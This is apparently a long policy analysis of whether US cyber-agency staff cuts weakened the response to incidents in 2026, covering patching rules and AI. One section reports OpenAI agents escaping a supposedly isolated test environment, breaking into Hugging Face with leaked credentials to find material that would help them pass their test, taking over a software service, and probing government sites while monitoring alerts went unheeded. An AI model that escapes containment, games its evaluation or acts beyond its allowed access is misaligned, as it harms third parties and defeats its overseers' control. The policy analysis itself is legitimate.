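The first complaint is overstated. Clayton is clearly in charge, the NSA has a permanent director, and CISA, despite having only an acting director, issued its directive under the June order three weeks early. Clayton also explained the outages on three television programmes on 22 November, so someone was speaking publicly for the government. But the official was right about the turnover. CISA has had three acting directors in less than two years, and the White House took only four days to change its mind about who would run ONCD.

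Clayton's authority is also weaker than his three titles suggest. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* explains that the national cyber director advises and coordinates but can't make any agency act. Similarly, Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, criticizes Congress for giving the director of national intelligence vague powers and less than full control of the intelligence agencies' budgets. Robert Gates, President Bush's first choice for the job, turned it down partly for that reason. Clayton can get agencies to cooperate as long as they believe Trump supports him.

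Even with Trump's full support, a coordinator can't do the agencies' work. If he orders a test of a model, someone at the NSA or CAISSI has to run it. He can call the heads of the largest banks in a morning, but he can't help thousands of water utilities repair their systems. When agencies disagree about how dangerous a model is, he needs specialists who can tell him whose evidence is better. Without them, he may believe the official he trusts most or the one who reaches him first. Davies could help with questions about networks, but judging AI models takes different skills.

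Companies may also be wary of dealing with an intelligence chief. Spy agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so they can use them, but companies that report flaws want them fixed. According to Horizon, OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency, rather than the NSA, should evaluate models. A visible role for CISA in the Force would give companies a civilian agency to work with.

Moving decisions into the White House also makes them harder to check. ONCD is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act because it has no legal powers of its own, and the constitutional separation of powers limits how far Congress can investigate it. When Democrats take over Congress in January, they will be able to demand much more information from CISA about its part in the federal response than from ONCD, which coordinates that response.

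## Can the government respond when an AI-related incident happens?

Federal officials called banks within minutes after JPMorgan Chase's systems failed in November 2026, but the government learns about many AI incidents only if a company tells it. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the FBI heard about it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. There appears to be no public evidence that the cuts delayed or worsened the response to any of the main incidents of 2026, but for some of them, the records that could settle the question aren't public.

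### The steps of a response

| Step | Who is responsible | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | CISA for civilian federal networks, the NSA for national security systems, owners for private networks | Sensors, and people to read the alerts |
| Notification | The FBI and CISA take reports | Companies with a duty or a reason to report |
| Attribution | The FBI, with help from intelligence agencies | Logs from the victim and the AI developer |
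| Containment | CISA can give orders to civilian agencies; companies act for themselves | Legal authority, and someone on call at the developer |
| Advice to others | CISA | Technical details and up-to-date contacts |
| Recovery | The system's owner, with CISA or the department for that industry | Backups, spare equipment and engineers |
| Review | No standing body since the Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members | Independence and access to evidence |

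AI agents make it harder to identify the source of an attack and to stop it. In an ordinary attack, investigators look for the person responsible, but an AI agent's developer may not know that its agent carried out the attack. Victims can block the agent from their networks, but only whoever runs it can shut it down.

The cuts can be blamed for a bad response only if a federal office did its job at one of these steps late or badly because staff were missing or an office had closed, and more staff would probably have changed the result. It isn't enough that the incident happened after the cuts. Good evidence would be a log showing that a victim's report sat unread for two days in a unit that had lost half its analysts, while the attacker moved on to other victims.

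### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began getting out on 8 July through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software. They found login credentials that people had left exposed online and used them between 11 and 13 July to break into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and data. The agents were looking for material that would help them pass the test. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

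OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In May its agents started leaving each other notes inside the software service, and a team saw some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and they shut it down, but testing resumed two days later. On 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face attack had ended, OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity that led it to the attack. Federal agencies don't monitor private companies' test environments, so they would almost certainly have missed these signs however many staff they had.

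Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, seems to have been the first to tell the government. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai) cites people familiar with the investigation who said that the FBI received an alert well before OpenAI noticed the hack. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

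Less is known about what the government did with the report. The FBI declined to comment to Satter and colleagues. On 23 July, ten days after the break-in ended, Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident. Hugging Face had contained the attack by replacing its credentials and tightening its controls, and OpenAI had determined that its own agents were responsible. The FBI may have done more than it has disclosed, but the companies carried out the most urgent steps.

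Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, but warning others was harder because only OpenAI had the records that could show where else its agents had been. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, outside researchers later linked the agents to incidents at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and at a dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after other people had reported them. CISA could have warned the other organisations if OpenAI had shared its records. Hiring more people wouldn't have solved this, because CISA has no general power to demand records from a developer.

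The review of the attack also depended on OpenAI. The company published a 37-page report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for the outside analysis and limited it to 7–13 July. Those dates excluded the warning signs in May. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May and sent the site oddly formatted files. Researchers who saw his evidence thought the agents were testing the site for weaknesses. Wiedermann-Moeller told Reuters that catching this in May could have prevented the July attack.

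The Cyber Safety Review Board could have chosen which period to investigate, though it couldn't have forced OpenAI to give evidence. The loss of the board is the clearest link between the administration's closures and this case, but it affected what the country could learn afterwards, not the speed of the response. To show that cuts slowed the response, investigators would need to know when the FBI received Hugging Face's report, when an agent first read it, and whether anyone contacted AI developers before 19 July. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that what policymakers learn about the attack depends on voluntary disclosure. It urged Congress to ask whether OpenAI had rules for reporting such incidents to the government, and whether its staff had followed them.

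### Federal agencies as targets

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer, AP reported. Probing means testing a system for weaknesses, which doesn't necessarily lead to a break-in. This incident may be a better test of the cuts than the Hugging Face attack, because CISA is responsible for helping to protect civilian federal networks and had lost about a third of its staff.

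Even a fully staffed CISA might have missed the probing, because automated programs scan public websites all the time and an agency could record the agents' requests without any reason to think they were unusual. OpenAI could have recognised its own agents much more easily, so a prompt report from the company would probably have helped more than extra analysts.

It is unclear whether any agency noticed the probing before OpenAI reported it, or what CISA did next. It would help to know when the agents' first requests appeared in an agency's logs, when OpenAI told the government, and when CISA warned other agencies. If CISA took weeks to pass on the warning, its staffing records might show why. Without such evidence, this incident neither supports nor refutes the claim that the cuts did harm.

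Nobody has publicly established who was responsible for a reported breach at the CIA and other spy agencies, or whether they used AI. The journalist Alisa Valdes-Rodriguez blamed the breach on Trump's deregulation of AI and accused him of having "gutted the government's own ability to find and stop hackers", but IBTimes UK's *Alisa Valdes-Rodriguez Warns Trump's AI Deregulation Could Weaken US Cybersecurity* found that her account didn't substantiate this.

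CISA's staff losses probably had little to do with the breach, because its directives exclude national security systems and certain intelligence systems. The shrinking of the intelligence director's office may not have mattered much either, because that office mainly coordinates agencies that defend their own networks. An investigation would have to find out how the hackers got in, how long they stayed and who should have noticed them. Speed alone wouldn't prove that they used AI, since ordinary software can also automate an attack. Investigators would need more direct evidence, such as the hackers' tools or an AI company's records.

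### The autumn outages

On 21 October 2026, organisations around the world rushed to fix serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Researchers' AI systems had helped find the flaws, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, and the emergency fixes affected banks, airlines, telecommunications companies and government services. CISA urged organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline. This shows that CISA could still issue general advice in an emergency, but not whether the advice reached small organisations or helped them.

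A second wave of outages came in mid-November. Some commentators attributed the outages to patches for flaws that AI had found, but companies and officials gave more varied causes.

| Organisation | Stated cause | Was it a patch for an AI-found flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A badly configured router and weak network monitoring | Apparently not |
| Microsoft 365 | A network change exposed a defect in a fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer | Possibly; the purpose of the fix is unclear |
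| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Unclear |
| Apple | An internal update | Unclear |

A Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times attributed recent tech outages to patches for flaws that AI had found. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026) quoted experts who thought this likely. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said patches sometimes cause short-term disruption. But Jay Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that there was no indication so far that the outages were related.

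These statements are compatible, because several companies could each cause an outage by patching in a hurry, with no other connection between the outages. But an explanation that is likely for the group may be wrong for a particular outage, as the air-traffic failure shows.

On 13 November a network failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide for more than four hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that a router's configuration had made data loop around the network and overload it. Two days earlier L3Harris, the company that runs the network, had blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre cables. AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Duffy disagreed, saying the equipment itself wasn't defective and calling the failure "our vendor's error". Neither explanation involves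 a security patch.

Duffy's account is incomplete because L3Harris still hadn't given the department its logs of the outage 19 days after it happened. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, asked why this installation had brought down the network when 68 earlier ones had caused no problems. Duffy also acknowledged that the FAA had not supervised its contractors well enough. More government engineers might have helped, but the FAA may not have lost such engineers in the cuts. Investigators would have to find out whether the people overseeing L3Harris had left since January 2025, and whether anyone in those jobs would normally have checked the router's settings.

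Federal officials responded much faster to trouble at the banks. After JPMorgan's outage on 16 November, officials from the Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, called lenders within minutes, one person told Vicens and Anand. They wanted to know whether the problem was spreading and whether it was a cyberattack, and asked the banks to reassure their customers. The regulator then planned a detailed investigation to check what the banks had told it. This is evidence that parts of the government can still respond, but banks have unusually close contact with their regulators, and water utilities have no equivalent of the comptroller's office.

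Moira Bergin, a senior Democratic aide on the House Homeland Security Committee, said after the outages that "we're seeing the consequences of deferred investment in security", according to MeriTalk. That may be true of some organisations, but no one has shown that the air-traffic failure was a security failure, and putting off investment for years is different from cutting federal staff in 2025.

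Critics have a stronger case on public communication. A former CISA official told Sabin that the outages had exposed weaknesses in how the administration communicates about cybersecurity, and Democrats complained that the administration had been slow to explain the outages. The same official thought Kirsten Davies, the nominee for national cyber director, would do better. That suggests the problem has more to do with who speaks for the government than with staffing levels.

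### AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in its software in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to the security company Qualys. Across all software, people had publicly disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, and attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 percent. An organisation that treats every flaw as urgent will therefore spend most of its time on flaws that nobody is attacking, but it can't simply wait to see which ones attackers choose.

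Patching quickly has its own risks. Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of a security company, told Vicens and Anand that emergency patches now go into important systems within hours, often without full testing. Many change parts that the rest of the system depends on. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official who now works at an investment firm, thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers. She said in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that AI lets companies find ten times as many flaws, but that some patches will cause problems when companies install so many.

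In 2021, CISA started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are already using, to help organisations choose which flaws to fix first. It set deadlines for federal agencies to fix these flaws but didn't penalise agencies that missed them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites a Verizon study of organisations in general, which found that they had completely fixed only 26 percent of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time for a complete fix was 43 days.

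### The three-day rule

In June 2026 CISA replaced the old deadlines with the directive it wrote under Trump's order. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) tells civilian agencies to ask four questions about each flaw:

- Is the affected system exposed to the internet or another public network?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Could an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

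| Deadline | Which flaws |
|---|---|
| 3 days | Those with at least three of the four risk factors (exposed, catalogued, automatable, total control) |
| 14 days | All other catalogued flaws; uncatalogued flaws on exposed systems that are also automatable or give total control |
| 60 days | Uncatalogued flaws that are automatable but not exposed, or exposed with no other risk factor |
| Next major upgrade | The rest |

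CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists every combination of the four risk factors and shows that three are enough to trigger the three-day deadline. Some descriptions of the rule mention the deadline only for flaws with all four. If AI finds a new flaw that is exposed, automatable and gives total control, agencies must therefore fix it within three days even if nobody has yet used it in an attack.

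If a catalogued flaw in the three-day group gives an attacker total control, agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* explains that a patch usually doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet these deadlines, so the rule probably doesn't explain the November outages, though some may have started early. FedRAMP (2026) requires cloud providers that serve the government to adopt matching rules by the same date.

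When CISA tested the new categories at one large agency, it found that about 1 percent of the agency's flaws would need fixing within three days and more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, therefore hopes the rule won't create extra work. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). An analyst in TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* expects smaller agencies to struggle most.

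An example shows how Butera and Beardsley could both be right. Everything in it except CISA's percentages is invented. Suppose an agency gets 10,000 new cases a month, where a case is one flaw on one machine. By those percentages, 100 cases would be due in three days, 3,900 would be due in 14 or 60 days, and 6,000 could wait for an upgrade. Suppose also that each urgent fix takes four hours, mostly for testing, and that people work eight hours a day, 20 days a month.

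| Urgent cases | When they arrive | Time to fix them | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Evenly over the month | Three days each | 2 or 3 |
| 100 | All at once | 14 days (ten working days) | 5 |
| 100 | All at once | Three working days | 17 |
| 1,000 | Evenly over the month | Three days each | 25 |

The agency needs only two or three people for the average month, but 17 if one bad flaw turns up on 100 machines at once. With five people, it could fix 30 of the machines on time. Alternatively, it could fix all 100 by spending about 70 minutes on each instead of four hours, mostly by testing less, which raises the risk of an outage. The last row uses Neuberger's estimate that AI finds ten times as many flaws.

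The agency could find some of the extra people by putting off the 6,000 less urgent fixes. If the 100 machines are identical, it could also test the patch once and install it everywhere automatically. This is harder for agencies with many different old systems, and those are often the systems that patches break.

The rule also creates work for CISA, which publishes answers to three of the four questions for every publicly listed flaw, or roughly 310 flaws a day at the 2026 rate. CISA presumably automates much of this, but if its ratings come late, agencies may not realise they have only three days to fix a flaw. Comparing how long CISA took to rate new flaws before and after it lost staff would be one of the most direct tests of whether the cuts weakened federal defences. The comparison would have to account for the growing number of flaws, which could slow the ratings even without staff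 losses.

Another problem is that some flaws have no patch. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that CISA's guidance doesn't address these flaws, or ones that attackers are using but CISA hasn't yet catalogued. The firm calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

### Keeping services running during an attack

Attackers are starting to find such flaws with AI, so even an agency that met every deadline could suffer a break-in. Google reported that criminals had used an AI model to help find an unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing computer systems and planned to attack many organisations with it, according to IBTimes UK. Google and the tool's supplier stopped them first. CISA has also warned that attackers are using AI agents to speed up and expand their attacks on federal agencies, other governments and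 critical infrastructure, MeriTalk reported on 2 December.

CISA's CI Fortify programme is meant to prepare infrastructure owners for major disruptions, according to International Business Times UK. Such preparation is valuable partly because it works even when the cause is unknown. If a water utility's staff can run its pumps by hand, they can keep water flowing whether an AI agent, a rushed patch or a badly configured router has disabled the computers.

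Large power companies can probably do much of this preparation themselves. A small utility may need someone to visit, work out which pumps matter most and rehearse a day without computers. CISA has fewer regional staff for this work than it had in January 2025. The number of small utilities that have completed such a rehearsal would be a good measure of whether CI Fortify is working.

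## Were the cuts justified?

The administration had good reasons to reorganise CISA but weak reasons to cut a third of its staff the way it did. Several critics agree that the agency had taken on too much. But mass dismissals and open buyouts removed people whether or not they did the work the administration objected to, and there is little evidence so far that AI can do their jobs.

### The administration's general defence

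The cuts at CISA were part of a larger effort. In May 2025 the White House (2025) asked Congress to reduce discretionary spending outside defence by $163 billion, or 23 percent, and to spend more on the military and border security. DOGE has claimed savings of more than $215 billion, though a budget analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued that errors in its accounts make this figure hard to verify, as Bhakta reported. The proposed cut to CISA of just under $500 million was only about 0.3 percent of the $163 billion, so the administration needed reasons specific to the agency.

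The administration also denies that the country has become less safe. In the Daily Herald's *The US has been cutting cyber defenses as AI boosts attacks*, from November 2025, a CISA spokeswoman said the agency was "steadfastly fulfilling its core mission". A senior official said some of the White House's progress had to stay secret, so outsiders can't check it.

Some public evidence supports the administration. In September 2025 a federal task force barred Acronis, a Swiss software company founded by a Russian expatriate, from intelligence contracts, a step the Biden administration had considered for years. Another case counts against the Trump administration. People close to the process said that senior Commerce officials had held up bans on some foreign products during trade talks with China. Both results depended mainly on officials' decisions, and more staff wouldn't have changed either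 one.

### Censorship and the core mission

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, accused CISA in 2025 of being "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The budget proposal said CISA should return to its core mission of defending federal networks and making critical infrastructure more secure, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A year later the White House called CISA's external engagement offices "a key hub in the Censorship Industrial Complex" that it said had targeted Americans, including Trump, for their speech.

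The accusation has some basis. During the 2020 election, CISA passed state and local officials' complaints about false posts to social media companies, which then decided whether to remove them. In 2023 a federal appeals court found that CISA's dealings with the companies had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2024 because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether CISA had broken the law.

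Brandon Wales, CISA's former executive director, replied that the agency had spent less than $2 million on countering false information when it last checked. That is about 0.07 percent of a $3 billion budget, which refutes Vought's claim about CISA's focus. The low spending doesn't resolve the legal complaint, because a few officials could pressure a social media company by email at almost no cost.

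Even if the legal complaint is right, it justifies only a small part of the cuts. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, told CyberScoop that CISA probably never needed to work on misinformation, but CISA had largely stopped doing so before Trump returned to office. Ending the rest would have provided at most 0.4 percent of the proposed savings.

The administration's case against the engagement offices is broader. Contacts with companies about speech would naturally go through such offices, but they also did other work. Layoffs in October 2025 affected a CISA team that contacted likely targets of hackers and explained what protection was available. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA rehired the dismissed engagement staff after a judge ruled that layoffs during the shutdown were invalid, although the White House still wanted to eliminate their offices. To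 justify eliminating them, the administration would have to show that the offices mostly policed speech or that the country could do without their other work.

### Duplicated programmes

The administration also wants to remove offices that duplicate effective state and federal programmes. Its example, in budget text quoted by AFCEA, is "certain targeted school safety programs". It also wants to consolidate redundant security advisers, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*.

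Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity official under Obama, told CyberScoop that CISA's policy staff overlapped with its operational staff. Kate DiEmidio, formerly CISA's director of legislative affairs, said the agency had grown quickly after its founding in 2018 and needed to refocus.

Merging two teams inside CISA can remove the kind of overlap Schwartz described without ending a service. Cuts to work that overlaps with the states are harder to judge, because the answer depends on whether someone else still does the work after CISA stops. A school that already gets good safety advice from its state may lose nothing. But a state's security centre mostly sees attacks in that state, so it can't fully replace MS-ISAC, the national centre that used one county's experience to warn the others.

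Lewis agreed that CISA "needed surgery", but with "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". His criticism fits the evidence. The administration identified some plausible duplication, but the buyouts reduced staff wherever people chose to leave.

### The right people or enough people?

CISA's acting directors have argued that having the right people matters more than headcount. Evidence from Gene Dodaro, who led the Government Accountability Office (GAO) until the end of 2025, partly supports them. Every two years the GAO publishes a list of the federal activities most at risk of waste or failure. Federal News Network's *‘How you do it matters’* (2025) reported that 20 of the 37 items on the latest list stemmed from agencies lacking the right skills or enough employees. Dodaro told Congress in early 2025 that the workforce "doesn't have the proper skills" for many important jobs. An administration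 that replaced some employees with better-qualified ones would have been following his advice.

The first rounds of cuts were a poor way to do that. Dismissing probationary staff removes the newest employees, who may have the most recent skills. Buyouts appeal to people who are close to retirement or can easily get another job. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral who runs the successor to the congressional commission on cyber policy, said of the losses, "It wasn't just too much, it was the wrong target set."

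The administration's best defense is that federal job protections make it slow and difficult to dismiss particular people. That explains why it used blunt methods such as buyouts, but not why it would expect the right people to stay. Managers could have listed the jobs CISA needed most and refused buyouts to the people doing them. If CISA made such a list, it does not appear to have published it. Its acting director could not point to any analysis when a congressman asked for one in January 2026.

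### Can AI make up for lost staff?

Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, made this claim most directly. In an August 2025 interview, reported in Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says* (2025), he said the administration was "100%" looking to AI to make up for lost employees. More than 148,000 civil servants had left by then. Barbaccia wanted AI to do repetitive tasks and quickly gather the information "that a human needs to make a decision", but he did not propose that it make the decisions.

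Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who worked in the Biden administration, replied that AI works well in government when employees decide how to fit it into their jobs. He said that firing experts and then trying to replace their knowledge with AI doesn't work.

A State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week, or 5 percent of a 40-hour week (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). As a rough comparison, if an agency loses a third of its staff, each remaining person has to do 50 percent more work to keep up. They would have to finish what used to take 40 hours in about 27, so AI would have to save them about 13 hours rather than two.

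A general-purpose chatbot is probably a poor guide to how much AI can help cybersecurity specialists. Mythos Preview completed simulated attacks that would take a person about 20 hours, so AI could save CISA's red teams far more time than such a chatbot would. It may create work elsewhere, because someone has to confirm and repair each flaw it finds. AI can therefore replace some of CISA's lost labour, but probably more in some roles than in others, and it is least likely to replace an adviser whom a utility manager knows and trusts.

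AI might replace staff in another way at the Agriculture Department. Rudolf Rojas, a programme manager and security lead there, said in October 2026 that keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks what an AI system does, was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, but only if the agency gave them minimal access, monitored them continuously, had analysed its networks and kept a buffer between them and the outside world.

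Rojas may be right that people can't check every action of a fast AI agent, even in a fully staffed agency. An agent that sorts routine alerts could be safe enough with tight limits. But he blamed cutbacks for the lack of people to check AI. That is very different from what Barbaccia described a year earlier, in 2025, when AI was supposed to help people make decisions.

Rojas was speaking about what his department can afford, and other officials disagree with him. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection supported human review. The National Nuclear Security Administration said it uses only certain models and monitors them continuously so that it can trust their output. Nobody at the event appears to have presented a comparison of an agency's errors before and after it replaced staff with AI, which is the most important evidence the claim lacks.

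Agencies also need people to introduce AI, and Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that the cuts removed the technologists who were doing that work. A federal task force had projected 750 hires in AI and related work by September 2025, but many of those already hired were still on probation when the dismissals began. The commentary adds that talk of using AI to cut staff made other employees less willing to try it, since they might be helping to eliminate their own jobs.

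DHS lost more than 800 IT managers in 14 months, and its AI Corps, which once had 50 positions, has reportedly disbanded. In FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*, Chris Kraft, who used to lead the corps, says he is recruiting ten people for a similar team at the Secret Service. He sees an advantage in placing them closer to the agency's work, but DHS is still partly rebuilding a team it already had.

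The timing also weakens the claim, because the government let people go before it had the AI tools that might eventually do much of their work. Mass dismissals began in February 2025. USAi, the government's platform for trying out AI models, opened that August, and CISA didn't get full access to Mythos until June 2026.

### Do companies and the NSA have the expertise anyway?

Project 2025 recommended breaking up CISA and giving its core responsibilities to other agencies. The NSA has highly skilled hackers and escaped the worst cuts. AI companies know their own models best, and big companies can buy security advice. CyberScoop found that some organisations had turned from CISA to industry alliances and consultants, so they have alternatives.

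People disagree about whether to rely on companies for security, as a dispute over telephone networks shows. In November 2025 the Federal Communications Commission dropped security rules that regulators had introduced after Chinese hackers broke into several phone companies. It called the rules "unlawful and ineffective" and relied instead on each company's promise to improve. Anne Neuberger, who oversaw cyber policy in Biden's White House, replied that the companies' security had been inadequate, since the hackers had gone undetected for years in some networks. Both could be right, because the rules may not have improved security, and companies' promises still give little assurance unless someone checks that they are kept.

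The same applies to AI models, and some of the strongest support for government expertise in them comes from people sympathetic to the administration. Dean Ball, whom Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* identifies as the main staff author of Trump's AI Action Plan, wants the government to have a robust capacity to test models for catastrophic dangers. Mahmood writes that the government has a role in the AI race "that the private sector cannot fill". *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, published by AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that delay in building government capacity does more harm as models improve, and that agencies need to see what AI companies are about to produce.

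Independent firms could check AI companies' claims, but they usually need the developer's permission and lack classified data on weapons. A government test of GLM-5.2 contradicted the developer's claims about coding.

The need to check companies' claims is therefore a strong argument against relying on companies for everything. It applies less to the cuts at CISA, because the Commerce Department's AI centre does most of the testing and the administration didn't cut its budget. It applies more to breaking up CWMD without reassigning its work on AI and weapons, and to losing the engineers who could tell an agency whether a supplier's AI product was safe.

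### Expertise is quicker to lose than to rebuild

Dodaro made this case with the most authority, because the GAO works for Congress and had criticised the government's cybersecurity under presidents of both parties. FedScoop's *Outgoing GAO chief warns of ‘taking our foot off the gas’* reports that he told senators in December 2025 that CISA had been improving. He feared that the government was now easing off and would "live to regret it". He also worried that CISA might not be able to protect infrastructure and help election officials before the 2026 midterms at the same time. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, called the loss of about a third of CISA's staff "obviously untenable".

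Chris Krebs, who was CISA's first director until Trump fired him in 2020, said in November 2025 that "headcount is down, and capacity is gutted". He knows the agency well but has a personal dispute with Trump, so Dodaro is the more persuasive witness. Mary Ellen Callahan, the former head of CWMD, argued on Federal News Network that the government should start rebuilding its expertise now. Rebuilding may take time if, as she thinks, much of her old office's value lay in relationships, because new employees can't quickly replace ten years of contacts.

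Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said that if the best people are somewhere else, "it definitely leaves us all vulnerable". He was less critical than the Democrats and hoped a permanent director would turn CISA around, but the White House later withdrew its nominee for the job. At a hearing in January 2026, he called "workforce continuity" essential to cyber defence, according to Utility Dive.

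The administration can plausibly argue that experience in some technical tasks loses value when technology changes quickly. Someone with 15 years of checking software by hand may be less useful in 2026 than a recent graduate who works well with AI. But experience still matters for knowing whom to call at a power company and which old machines will fail if someone patches them.

Dodaro's evidence also shows that the government had serious weaknesses before the cuts. The GAO has listed federal cybersecurity as high-risk since 1997, and about 600 of its 4,400 recommendations were still open. In autumn 2025, Senator Angus King, a Maine independent, and Montgomery concluded for the first time in their annual reports that the country's cyber defences had weakened. Their reports track progress on the old commission's recommendations, so their conclusion is an expert judgement about capacity and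 doesn't prove that more attacks succeeded.

### Small utilities and local governments

Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican who chairs a House subcommittee on military cyber policy, has gone further than most of his party in opposing the cuts. "Instead of cutting CISA, we should be expanding CISA's capabilities", he said at a conference covered by MeriTalk. At the same event, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, argued that AI lets smaller and poorer groups carry out sophisticated attacks on "soft targets" such as local governments, which often can't pay for their own defence. He also thought CISA's partnerships could help smaller organisations get advanced defensive tools.

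Defenders of the cuts argue that states and utilities should take responsibility for their own systems. A water company, for example, can charge its customers for security just as it charges them for pipes. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wants CISA to rely more on states.

For a very small utility, though, the cost is high. If a utility has 3,000 customers and a security engineer costs $150,000 a year, hiring one would cost each customer $50 a year, while sharing one with 49 other utilities of the same size would cost each customer $1. This is a good argument for sharing engineers, but a state could organise that as well as CISA could. The federal government's particular advantages are that it sees attacks across the whole country and has secret intelligence about the attackers.

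Critics are right that many small organisations now have no substitute for the federal help they lost. States could build some substitutes with money and time, but the administration reduced the help before they had done so, and by June 2026 it had not proposed moving the savings into state grants.

### Does the hiring drive concede the point?

The government is now looking for hundreds of people after pushing out about a thousand. Mullin told Congress that DHS plans to rebuild parts of CISA, according to GovCIO's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. Critics can cite this as evidence that the cuts were a mistake, but hiring alone doesn't prove it, because an organisation can dismiss some people and hire others when it needs different skills.

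Some evidence suggests a planned change. Mullin's goal of 2,800 employees would still leave CISA with 600 fewer than it had in January 2025. In October 2025 CISA laid off engagement staff, and within weeks its acting director was planning to hire for key mission areas, which is consistent with officials moving jobs from outreach to technical work. In MeriTalk's *Federal CIO Says AI, Tech Skills to Become Core Competencies*, Barbaccia says every federal employee will need technical and AI skills.

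But other evidence suggests that the administration misjudged how many people it needed. The White House's fiscal 2026 proposal implied about 2,324 full-time staff at CISA, and Mullin now wants roughly 20 percent more. AI's progress can't fully explain the change, because Nick Andersen was already looking for about 300 people in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos and Trump's June order gave CISA more work. CISA lost more people because of the DHS shutdown, which explains some of the later hiring but not the vacancies that were already hampering its work in November 2025. And the people who left included red-team members and threat-hunting leaders, whose work is central to the mission the White House said it wanted to protect.

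By starting the hiring drive, the administration conceded that CISA had become too small, but not that 3,400 was the right number of staff. The reversal is clearer in the case of AI specialists. The administration wanted agencies to use more AI, yet it dismissed or lost many of the people who could help them do so, then created the Tech Force to recruit people with similar skills.

### What evidence could settle

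| Disagreement of fact | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Did CISA's engagement offices mostly police speech? | Their work logs and spending by task |
| Did other bodies take over the services CISA ended? | A survey of the schools, counties and utilities that used them |
| Did the cuts keep the right people? | Skills and job records of those who left, compared with CISA's needs |
| Does AI make up for lost staff? | Delays and errors before and after an agency adopted it |
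| Are the recruits a planned change? | Staffing plans written before the cuts |

The GAO could answer some of these questions if it carries out the review that five House Democrats requested in August 2026. They complained in their letter that "little is known" about the effects on CISA's services or about its plans for replacing lost skills.

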